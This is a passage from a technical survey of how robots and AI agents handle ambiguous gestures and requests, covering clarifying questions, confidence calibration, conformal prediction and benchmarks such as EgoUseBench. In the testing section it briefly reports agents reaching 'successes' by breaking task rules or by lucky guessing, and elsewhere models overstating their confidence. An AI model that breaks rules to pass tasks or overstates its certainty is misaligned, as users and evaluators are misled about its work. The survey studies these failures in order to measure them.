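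Two smaller studies tested details of the model. Twenty people rated a gesture as clearer when it avoided the neighbouring object, even though the finger was equally far from the target. Angling the finger slightly away from the other bottle helped reliably only when the direct gesture was hard to read. The studies used still pictures, so a moving arm might be easier or harder to follow. The model also leaves out where the observer is standing, which mattered in the pictures. A robot that knows where its user is could add this by calculating how the line of its arm looks from the user's position.

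### Understanding the answer

People often give more information than a question asks for. In an experiment in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shridhar and Hsu, 2018), a robot described one object and people could correct it with "no, the red cup" instead of just "no". About 79% of the corrections copied the robot's way of describing things, and a few people said they would not have thought of phrases such as "top left" on their own. A robot can therefore use its question to show people which words it understands.

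An agent that expects only "yes" or "no" misses the extra information in a fuller answer. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, the user named the medicine they wanted, but the robot repeated its question about what the box looked like.

The person may also answer with another gesture. If they point at the bottles again, the robot should treat this as new evidence only to the extent that the aim differs from the first, because someone who points with a bent arm will probably do so both times. Asking the person to touch the bottle or step closer gives better evidence. The robot should also be careful about treating gaze as evidence, because people look at whatever it has just pointed at or lit up. For this reason, Rosen and colleagues' system ignored gaze for one second after each question.

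Some answers don't resolve the ambiguity, such as "the clear one" when there are two, or "yes" to "green or brown?" The agent should keep what it has learned and ask a different question. After "the clear one", for example, it could ask "glass or plastic?" to distinguish C from D.

A wrong answer to an agent's question can do more harm than no answer. Kwon and colleagues simulated a robot that searches a building for a particular cabinet, collects candidates and rules out those that don't fit the answers to its questions. It found the right cabinet in only 23.7% of searches, mostly because it often never came across it. Success fell to 21.2% when the researchers replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", and to 17.1% when they reversed a fifth of them, because the robot could not bring back a candidate it had ruled out. "Not sure" is therefore worth offering as an answer if it stops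 people from guessing. A list of candidates should also include "none of these", in case the right object isn't on it.

The agent should also not treat a "no" as final. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong, about the rate in the product-search study described earlier. If the person says "no" to bottle A, the agent's belief in A should fall from 0.40 to about 0.11, not to zero, and B becomes the most likely choice at 0.45. A later answer can then raise the belief in A again. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) describes a robot that similarly limits the effect of a "no" by blending its new belief with its old one, but treats a "yes" as certain.

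### How many questions to allow

Designers have set different limits on how many questions an agent may ask. Oyama and colleagues allowed one because more would take time and burden the user, while Kwon and colleagues allowed four and needed 2.2 on average. The number needed also depends on the form of the questions. Asking "this one?" about each of the four bottles, from most to least likely, takes 1.9 questions on average, the lowest average possible with yes-or-no questions. Asking about colour first takes 1.3, because a second question is needed only when the answer is "clear".

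The robot should compare acting with asking again before each further question. After the answer "clear", its belief in C is 0.67. If the right bottle is worth 10 and a wrong one causes no loss, a second question is worthwhile if its burden on the person is less than 3.3 on the same scale. People probably lose patience with repeated questions, so the robot should treat each one as a greater burden than the last. A sensible starting limit for household requests is one question, or two if the action is hard to undo. If the robot is still unsure after that, it can bring both bottles or ask the person to touch the right one.

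When an agent has to ask several questions, people seem to prefer answering them together. In a study by Kwon and colleagues, 20 people did other things while a robot searched, and 14 said they would rather wait longer and then answer three questions in a row than answer questions spread through the search.

### People who cannot easily speak or point

None of these experiments tested people who have difficulty speaking or pointing, so the following advice is inferred from how each form of question works. A person who can't speak can answer a yes-or-no question with a nod, a button or a blink. Someone whose hands shake may find it easier to say a letter than to point, if the agent has put a different letter beside each candidate. Letters also work for people who can't tell the colours apart. A blind user needs the agent to describe the differences in words.

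Some communication aids highlight options one at a time until the user presses a switch. A robot could do the same with bottles, starting with the most likely one. Given the robot's beliefs in the example, the user would reach the right bottle after 2.0 highlights on average, compared with 2.5 in a random order. The robot would also have to wait at each bottle long enough for the user to respond. If it moves on after two seconds and the user needs three to press the switch, it will bring the wrong bottle every time.

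## Calibrating confidence and training agents to ask

An agent uses the probabilities it assigns to possible referents to decide whether to ask and what to ask. If those probabilities are too high, it will act when it should ask, even if the designer has carefully weighed the harm of wrong actions against the burden of unnecessary questions.

Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence whenever it picks a bottle but picks the right one only 70% of the time. Picking the right bottle adds 10 points to its score, and asking a question subtracts 2.

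| Loss from a wrong bottle | What the robot expects from acting | What acting really brings | What asking brings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | Acts when it should ask |
| 5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 | Acts when it should ask |
| 40 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 8.0 | Asks, correctly |

The robot chooses wrongly when the threshold for asking is between 70% and 90%. With a loss of 40, the threshold is 96%, so the robot asks despite its overconfidence.

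A constant gap between a robot's reported confidence and its accuracy is easy to correct. The designer records a few hundred choices, finds that the robot is right 70% of the time when it reports 90%, and has it use 70% instead. But this corrects only the average. Suppose half of the requests are clear and the robot gets 95% of them right, while the other half are ambiguous and it gets 45% right. A robot that reports 70% for every request is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the requests that need a question from those that don't. If a wrong bottle causes no loss, it will ask every time and gain 8.0 on average. A robot that could distinguish the two kinds would ask only about the ambiguous requests and gain 8.75.

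Useful confidence therefore has to match the robot's success rate and be lower when the robot is about to make a mistake. Researchers often measure the second property with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mistake gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that rank every mistake below every correct answer give 1.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

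An agent built on a language model or VLM can get a confidence figure in three main ways.

| Source | How the agent gets it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | It reads the probabilities the model gave to the words or letters of its answer | Many commercial models hide them, and they are often too high |
| Stated confidence | It has the model write down a number | The number is often too high, and producing it takes up some of the model's reasoning |
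| Agreement among repeated samples | It runs the same request several times and counts matching answers | Each run adds time and expense, and a consistent mistake looks certain |

Token probabilities can mislead even when they are available. A long description usually has a lower probability than a short one because it contains more words. Designers can avoid this by labelling each candidate with a letter and having the model answer with just the letter, but models may favour certain letters. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E and against A and B. The probabilities can also be far too high, as they were in the puzzle study.

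Any model can be prompted to state its confidence, but Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found that stated confidence was also too high. GPT-5.1 reported its confidence at every step of simulated shopping, household and web tasks. Across three prompts and five sets of tasks, its final confidence always exceeded its success rate, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Matsnev suggests that models tend to justify actions they have already chosen.

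Stated confidence was sometimes still a good warning signal. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on the shopping tasks and 0.85 on the household tasks, but only 0.42, worse than chance, on copies of real websites. Designers can't assume a signal that works in one setting will work in another.

A high AUROC can also have nothing to do with confidence. When Matsnev multiplied the confidences from every step of a household task and adjusted for the number of steps, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92. Failed tasks had more steps, and the combined score still fell as the number of steps rose, so it mostly reflected task length. A robot that takes several looks at an unclear gesture could produce a misleadingly high AUROC for the same reason.

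### Ten clicks instead of one

Repeated sampling suits computer-use agents because a model that is unsure where to click will often click in different places. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses this to decide which clicks to trust. It gives a model the same instruction and screenshot ten times, with some randomness each time, and records where the model clicks. It then lays a grid over the screen, finds the squares where the clicks collected, and joins neighbouring squares into regions.

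It then computed three uncertainty scores from the share of the clicks in each region. If the shares are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the scores are approximately

- runner-up score: *p*₂ / *p*₁
- spread: the entropy of the shares, divided by its largest possible value
- lack of focus: 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

The combined score weights lack of focus at 0.6 and each of the others at 0.2. Two hypothetical examples show how the score works.

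| Where the ten clicks fell | Runner-up | Spread | Lack of focus | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 on "Save", 1 on "Print" | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 6 on "Save", 3 on "Save As", 1 on "Print" | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

No single score was best for every model. The runner-up score worked best alone for the GTA1 model, but for one version of GUI-Actor it did slightly worse than chance.

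Wang and colleagues tested six models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult set of screenshots from professional software. The combined score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82. For the four models that also provided token probabilities, the combined score's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of the token probabilities. Ten samples gave a better signal than five, but fifteen added little.

The last step is to choose how much uncertainty to accept. The designer first sets a limit on errors, such as 30% of the clicks the agent carries out. For each possible uncertainty threshold, the software then counts how many clicks in a separate labelled set it would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. Because a small sample can understate the true error rate, the software compares the limit with an upper bound on that rate. If 20 of 100 accepted clicks were wrong, the 95% upper confidence bound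 would be about 28%, so that threshold would satisfy a limit of 30% but not one of 25%. The software picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies the limit.

Clicks above the threshold went to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Alone, Gemini got 53.3% of the clicks right, and the smaller Holo1.5-7B got 52.4%. Together they got 58.7% at the strictest setting Wang and colleagues reported for the combination. That setting still allowed 34% of the accepted clicks to be wrong, which is far too many for deleting files or approving payments. In the same comparison, GTA1 could not meet a limit below 46%. The limits were this high because the models got some clicks wrong consistently, and those clicks looked as certain as correct ones, so no threshold could separate them. The calibration step at least reveals this problem before anyone uses the agent. A stronger model on simpler screens could probably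 meet a stricter limit.

SafeGround measures how unreliable the model is, not how ambiguous the instruction is. Every instruction in its test had one correct region. If a user types "close this" and the screen has two identical close buttons, a model that always picks the left one will appear certain across ten runs. Similarly, an editor could interpret the loop as two rows on all ten runs, but that consistency wouldn't show that the user meant two rows. Using a stronger model may help find a small icon that a weaker one missed, but it won't settle whether the user wanted the third row deleted.

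An agent could still adapt the method by having the model list the user's possible meanings, with a probability for each, and comparing the lists across runs. If every run gives about 60% to "two rows" and about 40% to "three rows", the model is consistent and the instruction is ambiguous, so the agent should ask. If the runs contradict each other, the agent should first look again or try a better model.

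### Keeping every plausible candidate

Conformal prediction keeps every candidate that scores above a cut-off chosen from past cases, and it doesn't rely on the model's probabilities being accurate. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo, which acts if only one candidate remains and otherwise asks for help.

To set the cut-off, a designer collects requests with known answers and records the probability the robot gave to the right candidate for each. With *N* requests and an allowed error rate *ε*, the cut-off is the *k*th lowest of those probabilities, where *k* is *ε*(*N* + 1), rounded down. With 99 requests and an allowed error rate of 10%, it is the tenth lowest. If a new request resembles the old ones, the probability of its right candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Ten of the hundred possible places are below the cut-off, so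 the robot will drop the right candidate about 10% of the time.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.22. The robot would handle the bottles from earlier examples as follows.

| Beliefs | Candidates kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.15 | The left bottle | Fetches it |
| 0.54, 0.46 | Both | Asks |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | A and B | Asks "A or B?" |

In the last case, the right bottle is missing from the question 30% of the time if the beliefs are accurate. The guarantee allows this because it holds on average across all requests, so easy ones can make up for hard ones. A robot should therefore offer "neither" as an answer even when its cut-off came from conformal prediction.

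KnowNo had a language model write four possible next steps for a typed instruction, then added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It measured confidence by the token probabilities the model assigned to the letters labelling the five options. For an instruction with several steps, KnowNo set the cut-off using the lowest confidence across the steps, so that the guarantee covered the whole sequence. "Put this next to that" would need the same treatment, since the robot has to get both objects right.

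In a test with a robot arm sorting toy food, the target was 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and finished the task in 74%. Without help, those rates were 41% and 38%. With help available, the robot asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which MIGU also uses to shorten its list, adds candidates from most to least likely until their probabilities reach a chosen total. When tuned to plan correctly as often, this method asked at 72% of steps.

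In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time and asked in 67% of trials. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked in 86% of cases. The most useful property of conformal prediction is that a model with poor confidence estimates can still reach the target, though its users have to answer more questions.

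### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers the chance that the right candidate is on the list, and it depends on several conditions.

The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble those used for calibration. If a designer collects 400 gestures from colleagues who point with a straight arm at 1 m, the cut-off may not be reliable for a grandmother who waves an open hand from across the room. The guarantee can also hold on average while failing badly for one person, because that person's errors barely change an average over hundreds of requests from other people. A household robot should therefore check its cut-off against its own users' gestures.

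KnowNo also assumes that the robot knows what is in the room and can carry out its plan. In the kitchen test, the robot planned correctly 87% of the time but finished the task only 76% of the time. With pointing, camera errors in locating the wrist also affect the robot's beliefs, so the calibration examples should come from the same camera and software the robot will use.

The robot's success also depends on the person answering correctly, which Terashima and colleagues highlight as an assumption. If a robot with a target success rate of 85% asks in two-thirds of cases and a tenth of the answers are wrong, its success rate could fall to about 79%.

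Finally, some mistakes are worse than others, so a designer can set a separate cut-off for each class of action, allowing, for example, 10% errors for actions the user can undo and 1% for permanent ones. But stricter limits need more data. With fewer than 99 examples, *k* rounds down to zero at a limit of 1%, so the agent has to keep every candidate and always ask.

### What has followed KnowNo

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and relax some of these conditions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trained the language model for use with conformal prediction, which shortened the lists and led to fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, tests a version that needs no token probabilities and so could work with closed models. It also cites a 2024 extension of KnowNo that accounts for each action's risk.

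*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a VLM compare descriptions of those outcomes with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If several outcomes remain after the cut-off, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot doesn't know how to do the task, so it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction.

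The VLM's raw confidence was so unreliable that conformal prediction kept too many options and the robot asked too often. Having the VLM reason step by step made this worse, and in some tests the robot asked in nearly every case. Splitting the judgment in two helped. The VLM first listed what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and then scored every outcome under each possibility. For "put the cup in a bin", this stops the model from favouring the left bin just because most of the sampled movements ended there. An agent that reads gestures could similarly list "two rows" and "three rows" before choosing an edit.

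On twenty ambiguous instructions about a cup and two bins, the robot succeeded 50% of the time when it relied on the VLM alone, 65% when it could ask, and 80% after it had also learned from human corrections. The system was calibrated on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and the test instructions came from the same set, so the results don't show how well the confidence cut-off would work with new wording.

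When several options are acceptable, KnowNo requires only one of them to be on the list, which is enough if the user would be happy with either soda. Yuan and colleagues' version aims to keep every option that fits the instruction, so that the robot can show the person all of them. This works better for "two rows or three?", because an editor that kept only one reading would act without asking.

### Rewarding questions that change the result

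A calibrated agent can use a fixed rule to decide when to ask. Alternatively, developers can train the agent on the consequences of asking, so that it learns which questions are worth the interruption. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for text tasks such as planning a trip or changing a booking.

CLEAT compares two ways of continuing the same conversation. In one, the agent first asks a particular question and receives an answer. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, and may still ask something later. The user's hidden goal is the same in both. The value of the question is

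average result after asking − average result after carrying on

Suppose a robot scores 10 points for picking the right bottle and 0 for picking the wrong one. In two trials without asking a question, it picks correctly once, for an average of 5. In two trials where it first asks about colour, it picks correctly both times, for an average of 10. With a 1-point penalty for each question, asking is worth 4 points. If both bottles are green, the answer doesn't help the robot choose, so asking is worth −1.

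The training used five continuations per situation: two without the added question, two with a question that looked promising, and one with another question, so that the agent would also learn about options it had undervalued. A small network learned to predict the value of each question, while the main model learned from the actual results. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero. A full training run could involve about 9,600 continuations, far more than real users would tolerate, so a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played the user. It was given the hidden goal and answered the agent's questions.

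As an agent learns, asking becomes less useful if the agent gets better at guessing and more useful if it gets better at using answers. When the researchers stopped updating the small network during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

CLEAT also shows a weakness in choosing questions by information gain. The agent did worse on all six sets of tasks when the researchers guided its training with an estimate of information gain instead of the value of the question. A user who explains why they are deleting the rows may reveal a lot without settling whether to delete the third row. Choosing by information gain is safe only if the agent measures its uncertainty about the choice it faces, as in the bottle calculations.

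On IN3, a test that mixes vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. It correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, up from 65.7% before training. Because the overall figure is lower than the figure for vague instructions, the agent must have asked needlessly on at least 16% of the complete ones.

The agent was better at deciding to ask than at finding out everything that mattered. On another test, AskMind, it obtained all the missing information in only 34.9% of tasks. Huang and colleagues did not penalize questions unless the test already did, and all the users were simulated. The results show that an agent can learn when a question improves its work, but they don't show whether it can learn when a busy person would welcome one.

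### Asking through a prompt

Matsnev tried to get a similar result without training by prompting the model to score both its confidence in its next action and the incompleteness of the user's request. If the incompleteness score reaches 0.5, the model has to ask. A single confidence score wouldn't distinguish between bottles that look alike from the current viewpoint and a request that doesn't specify which bottle.

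Five models attempted shopping and household tasks, half of which Matsnev had made vague by removing details such as a colour or a destination. They recognised vague tasks better overall than when prompts asked for a single confidence figure, but the effect varied greatly.

| Model and tasks | Vague tasks it asked about | Tasks it asked about that were vague | Success with one confidence figure | Success with two |
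|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 11% | 27% | 25% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, household | 48% | 94% | 36% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, household | 93% | 59% | 54% | 23% |
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 83% | 69% | 11% | 19% |

Given the same wording, GPT-5.1 asked too rarely and DeepSeek asked too often. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of vague household tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%, but DeepSeek still asked about nearly all of them. A developer would have to set the limit separately for each model, and again after every update.

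The extra instructions could also get in the way of the task. On ordinary web tasks, GPT-5.1's success fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev found that the model spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action. DeepSeek's drop on the household tasks is harder to explain, because it had already asked about 90% of the vague ones with the simpler prompt. Each figure comes from about 100 tasks, so small differences mean little.

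Matsnev concludes that developers should train this ability into the model. He cites SAGE-Agent, in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. A prompt is still a reasonable stopgap for a closed model if the developer also measures its effect on ordinary tasks.

### How training goes wrong

Training can make an agent ask too many questions if they carry no penalty and the simulated user is always patient, or if the training set contains too many ambiguous cases. Suppose an agent asks about 85% of ambiguous requests and 20% of clear ones. If half of the requests are ambiguous, 81% of its questions are necessary. If only a tenth are ambiguous, as might be true in a tidy kitchen, the figure drops to 32%, and users will think the agent asks too much. The designer should therefore calibrate on a realistic mixture, even if the training set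 has more ambiguous cases.

Training can also make an agent ask too few questions. An agent that gets a reward of 10 for a correct guess and no penalty for a wrong one has little reason to ask about a choice between two candidates if asking carries a penalty of more than 5. If every training example has a single correct answer and no opportunity to ask, the agent learns that it should always guess. An agent that rarely asks at the start may also never discover that questions help, which is why CLEAT reserved some of its continuations for neglected ones.

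Rewards can also distort the agent's stated confidence, because an agent that gains more for sounding sure will sound sure. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward equal to the square of the difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that is right 70% of the time incurs an average penalty of 0.25 if it says 90% and 0.21 if it says 70%. No other answer gives a lower average penalty than 70%, so the agent does best by stating its confidence honestly.

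### A proposed recipe for gestures

The training and calibration studies above used typed instructions. The proposed recipe below applies their methods to pointing and marks, but none of those studies tested it as a whole.

The designer would start with matched scenes that differ in only one respect.

| What varies | Clear version | Ambiguous version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The arm points at the left bottle | The arm points at the gap |
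| Scope | The loop takes in 5% of the third row | The loop takes in 45% of it |
| Place | "Put it there", with one empty shelf | "Put it there", with a tray on the table |
| Action | "Delete these" | "Deal with these" |

Without matched pairs, the agent could learn a shortcut such as "two bottles means ask". It should decide whether to ask based on where the arm points, so the training set also needs scenes with two bottles and a clear gesture.

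Each scene would need two kinds of label. The person who made the gesture would record what they meant. About twenty other people would say what they thought it meant, and the split in their answers would show how ambiguous the gesture was. If eleven choose the left bottle and nine the right, the agent shouldn't learn that "left" is simply correct. Twenty people would measure an even split to within about 11 percentage points, compared with about 22 for five people.

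An agent that interprets pointing should learn its probabilities from what the pointers meant, using the squared penalty, rather than from the readers' answers. Observers standing to one side tend to guess too high, so an agent trained only on their answers would learn the same error. The designer should use the readers to choose scenes and check the agent's uncertainty. Even if all twenty readers are wrong in the same direction, the gesture may be clear to an agent that follows the line from eye to fingertip.

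The designer would then keep the scene the same but vary how much harm a mistake does and how much a question disturbs the person. In one version the editor moves the rows to a holding area, and in another it destroys them. The person might be waiting at the table or busy on the phone. The reward would be the gain from the right action, minus the loss from a wrong one and a penalty for each question. The agent would see a description of these circumstances, so it could learn to ask more when mistakes are worse. The results from UnderSpecBench suggest that designers can't count on a general model to make this adjustment unprompted.

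Finally, a simulated user would answer the agent's questions. It would know the intended target, but it would sometimes say "that one", fail to reply, or give a wrong answer, perhaps in 10% to 15% of cases. If it pointed again, it would usually repeat its original aiming error. These flaws are needed because an agent trained with a perfect simulated user would trust every "yes".

CLEAT's comparison between asking and carrying on would be easier to make here than in a long conversation, because once the designer knows which bottle the person meant, software can work out the result of picking each bottle without moving a robot. One recorded gesture could therefore supply hundreds of practice decisions, with different penalties and answers.

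After training, the designer would set the cut-off using real gestures from people who were not in the training set. The designer would have to repeat this whenever the agent changed, because its old confidence figures might no longer mean the same thing. For that reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrated after each round of learning.

### Whether there are enough data

Suitable training data is scarce because few recordings of ambiguous gestures include both several readings and the person's known intention. YouRefIt, for example, pairs each gesture with a description of one target. A model could learn from it where people point, but not how often observers disagree about what "that one" alone refers to.

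The objection is weaker for calibration than for training. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 typed examples in about 1.5 hours when each needed a single decision, and Yuan and colleagues calibrated with 80. Under the formula in KnowNo, with a target of 85%, the share of cases in which the right candidate stays on the list would typically land within about 4 percentage points of the target with 80 examples, and within about 2 with 400. Gestures would take longer to record, but if twenty people each spent ten seconds on each of 400 scenes, their readings would take about 22 hours in total, which is feasible for a small laboratory.

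Training needs far more examples, and most would have to be simulated. This can work: training on simulated pointing alone improved Qwen3-VL-8B's score on real images. But the designer's assumptions get built into the simulator. If the simulated people always aim carefully, with errors of 2° or 3°, the agent will be badly overconfident with ordinary video, where the errors are several times larger. The simulator should draw its errors from real recordings, including bent arms, open hands and people who look at the robot instead of the bottle.

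Editors can collect data more easily, by recording which selection a user keeps after drawing a loop. With permission, this could provide thousands of examples from ordinary work. But Zheng and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers unchanged, so training an editor on every accepted preview would reinforce some of its mistakes. It would be better to train mainly on corrections and to check a small sample by asking users directly.

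Real gestures from people with tremors, limited reach or unusual ways of pointing will remain the hardest to collect, and a simulator built from other people's recordings is least likely to reproduce them accurately. For these users, the agent should start with a cautious cut-off for acting without asking, and adjust it as they confirm or correct its choices.

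## Testing whether an agent resolves gestures well

A robot that always picks the left bottle will be correct about half the time when people point between two bottles. A test that records only whether people got the bottle they wanted counts those guesses as successes, so its score is a poor guide to how the robot will do in a kitchen where people usually want the bottle on the right.

Other kinds of agent have the same problem. *AgentLens* (2026) examined coding agents whose fixes worked but whose methods were poor, such as repeating similar changes until one succeeded. These "lucky passes" made up 0.5% to 23.2% of successes, depending on the model. An agent can also reach the right result by breaking the rules, as many did in AM-BENCH. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), researchers found such violations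 in 27% to 78% of reported successes on customer-service tasks.

### EgoUseBench

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) checks for lucky guesses directly. It tests computer-use agents that receive video from a wearable camera, so a user can ask for more of the tortillas they are cooking with. The 693 tasks draw on more than 74 hours of first-person recordings. Agents shop, save videos or bookmark places on copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, and a program checks whether the website's final state matches an acceptable result.

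Six models attempted the same 200 tasks in three settings. They succeeded 86.1% of the time on average when the researchers spelled out the final request in text, and 64.2% when the models had the user's original wording and the whole recording in advance. When the video arrived in eight-second pieces while the agent worked, the average was 63.4%, a relative drop of 26.3% from the explicit instructions. The other 93 tasks combined several complications.

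In most of the 200 tasks, the user changed the request or the scene changed partway through. In the 28 "Clarify" tasks, the request could refer to several things in view, and an agent that asked a question received a prepared answer. The table shows how many of these tasks each model completed.

| Model | Explicit text | Whole recording in advance | Video during the task | Runs with a question (video during the task) |
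|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 20 | 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 27 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| qwen3.5-27b | 26 | 11 | 16 | 0 |

The models completed 97% of these tasks with explicit text and 63% with video during the task, a larger drop than for the 200 tasks as a whole. Having the whole recording in advance didn't help, because more video can't show which of two visible things the user means. Asking the user could have helped, but the agents did so in only 3 of 168 runs with video during the task, and all three succeeded.

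Chen and colleagues then reviewed all 78 Clarify successes by the four models with the highest overall scores. They read everything the agent had received by the time it selected the item it kept, and judged whether that was enough to identify what the user meant.

| Model | Successes | Had an answer from the user | Had enough evidence without asking | Still ambiguous | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
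| GPT-6.1 Terra | 23 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 20 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 78 | 3 | 3 | 69 | 3 |

The four models succeeded in 78 of their 112 runs (70%). In 69 of those successes, at least two readings of the request still called for different items. The models succeeded after clearly receiving enough information in only 5% of all runs.

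In one task, the user wanted the candy right next to a blue bag of Airheads, which had a bag of Trolli on its left and one of Russell Stover on its right. Terra asked which one the user meant, learned it was the one on the left, and added Trolli to the cart. Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek added Trolli without asking. All four carts were identical, so all four agents passed.

A simple correction for guessing would have missed most of the correct guesses. With two candidates, an agent that understands half of the requests and guesses at random on the rest should score 75%. Gemini scored 75%, so the correction would credit it with understanding half of the requests, but the reviewers found clear grounds for its choice in only two successes. If Terra's five failures were also guesses, it guessed right 20 times out of 25. The models may have guessed better than chance because one reading seemed more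 natural, both to them and to the people who wrote the tasks.

The review shows that the agents lacked information. Acting on a good guess can still be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, but a question in EgoUseBench used only one of the agent's 20 steps. Agents that weighed that step against the risk of a mistake should have asked much more often.

EgoUseBench's researchers wrote requests to accompany existing recordings, and those requests refer to the scene in words. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can work out what a phrase like "that one" refers to, but not how well it reads a deliberate pointing gesture.

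### Scenes that expose guessing

A gesture test can use matched scenes like those in the training recipe, as long as the agent has never seen the test scenes. For one shelf, the designer would film a person pointing at the left bottle, at the right bottle and at the gap between them, using the same words each time. If a mistake would be serious, the agent should pick the left bottle in the first scene, pick the right bottle in the second and ask which one the person means in the third. The agent passes a set only if it gets all three scenes right, so an agent that always picks left, always asks or never asks fails every set.

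In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) used a similar comparison to find out why agents succeed. They planted either the correct answer or a wrong one in the same place among the agents' sources. In one group of tests, agents scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer planted, so their success depended partly on the planted answer. A gesture can be tested the same way by moving the arm from one bottle to the other. If the robot's choice doesn't change, it wasn't using the gesture.

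Text benchmarks show why a test needs both clear and ambiguous versions of each instruction. *AmbiK* contains 1,000 kitchen instructions in clear and ambiguous versions that differ by only a few words. The older models tested on it, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, tended to either always ask or never ask, so each would have done well on half of the test. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) has four versions of each of its 50 robot tasks: clear, ambiguous, impossible and unsafe. A gesture test could also include an impossible instruction, such as a point at an empty shelf, where picking the nearest bottle and asking "left or right?" are both wrong.

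**Labels.** As in the training recipe, each scene needs a record of the target the person meant and of how many observers chose each object. Li and colleagues' volunteers recorded their targets in the real images by naming each object aloud as they pointed at it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among expert labellers often reflects real ambiguity, which a majority vote erases. The observers should watch from the agent's camera position, because Herbort and colleagues found that viewpoint affects how people interpret pointing. If most observers pick the wrong object, the positions of the person's eye and fingertip can show whether the person aimed badly. The designer should report badly aimed gestures separately.

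In some test scenes, the words and gestures should conflict, since conflicting cues cut the success rate of He and colleagues' simulated robot to 2%. People produce such conflicts naturally. In *Understanding Gesture and Speech Multimodal Interactions for Manipulation Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020), some participants said "roll clockwise" while turning their hand the other way. In *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026), 124 people chose gestures to go with three voice commands for a vehicle, and 15.1% of their choices differed from the expected gestures, though confusing on-screen labels may have caused some of these mismatches.

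A speaker's words and gesture can conflict without either being a mistake. *Targeting in Language* describes a woman who looks at a man's mouth, points at her own teeth and says, "You have got something in your teeth right here." She means his teeth, and he understands. The test should therefore include both conflicts that a listener can resolve and ones that need a clarifying question, and use the observers' answers to tell them apart.

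The test should also vary how much harm an error would cause and how much a question would interrupt the user, as the training recipe does. If the user draws the same loop around the same rows, the agent should ask more often when the editor can't restore deleted rows and less often when the user is on the phone.

**New people, rooms and interfaces.** People tend to keep the same style of pointing, so all recordings of one person should be in either the training set or the test set. The same applies to rooms. Variety in one respect doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. Li and colleagues simulated 1,838 scenes but used only 42 versions of an arm and hand, and only eight people supplied the real images. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), which tests software that animates pointing, has five rooms, but all 100 test clips come from one of them, so a method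 that happens to suit that room would score well. For marks on a screen, the test should include programs, pens and touchscreens that are new to the agent.

### What to measure

An agent has to interpret the gesture, judge how uncertain that interpretation is, and choose what to do, and no single score measures all three. The designer should record the agent's belief about what the gesture means before it asks any questions, then record its questions and final action.

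| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases in which the agent's most likely candidate is the intended one |
| Negative log-likelihood | Average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the agent's belief in the intended candidate |
| Brier score | Average of (belief − outcome)² added up over all candidates, where the outcome is 1 for the intended candidate and 0 for the others |
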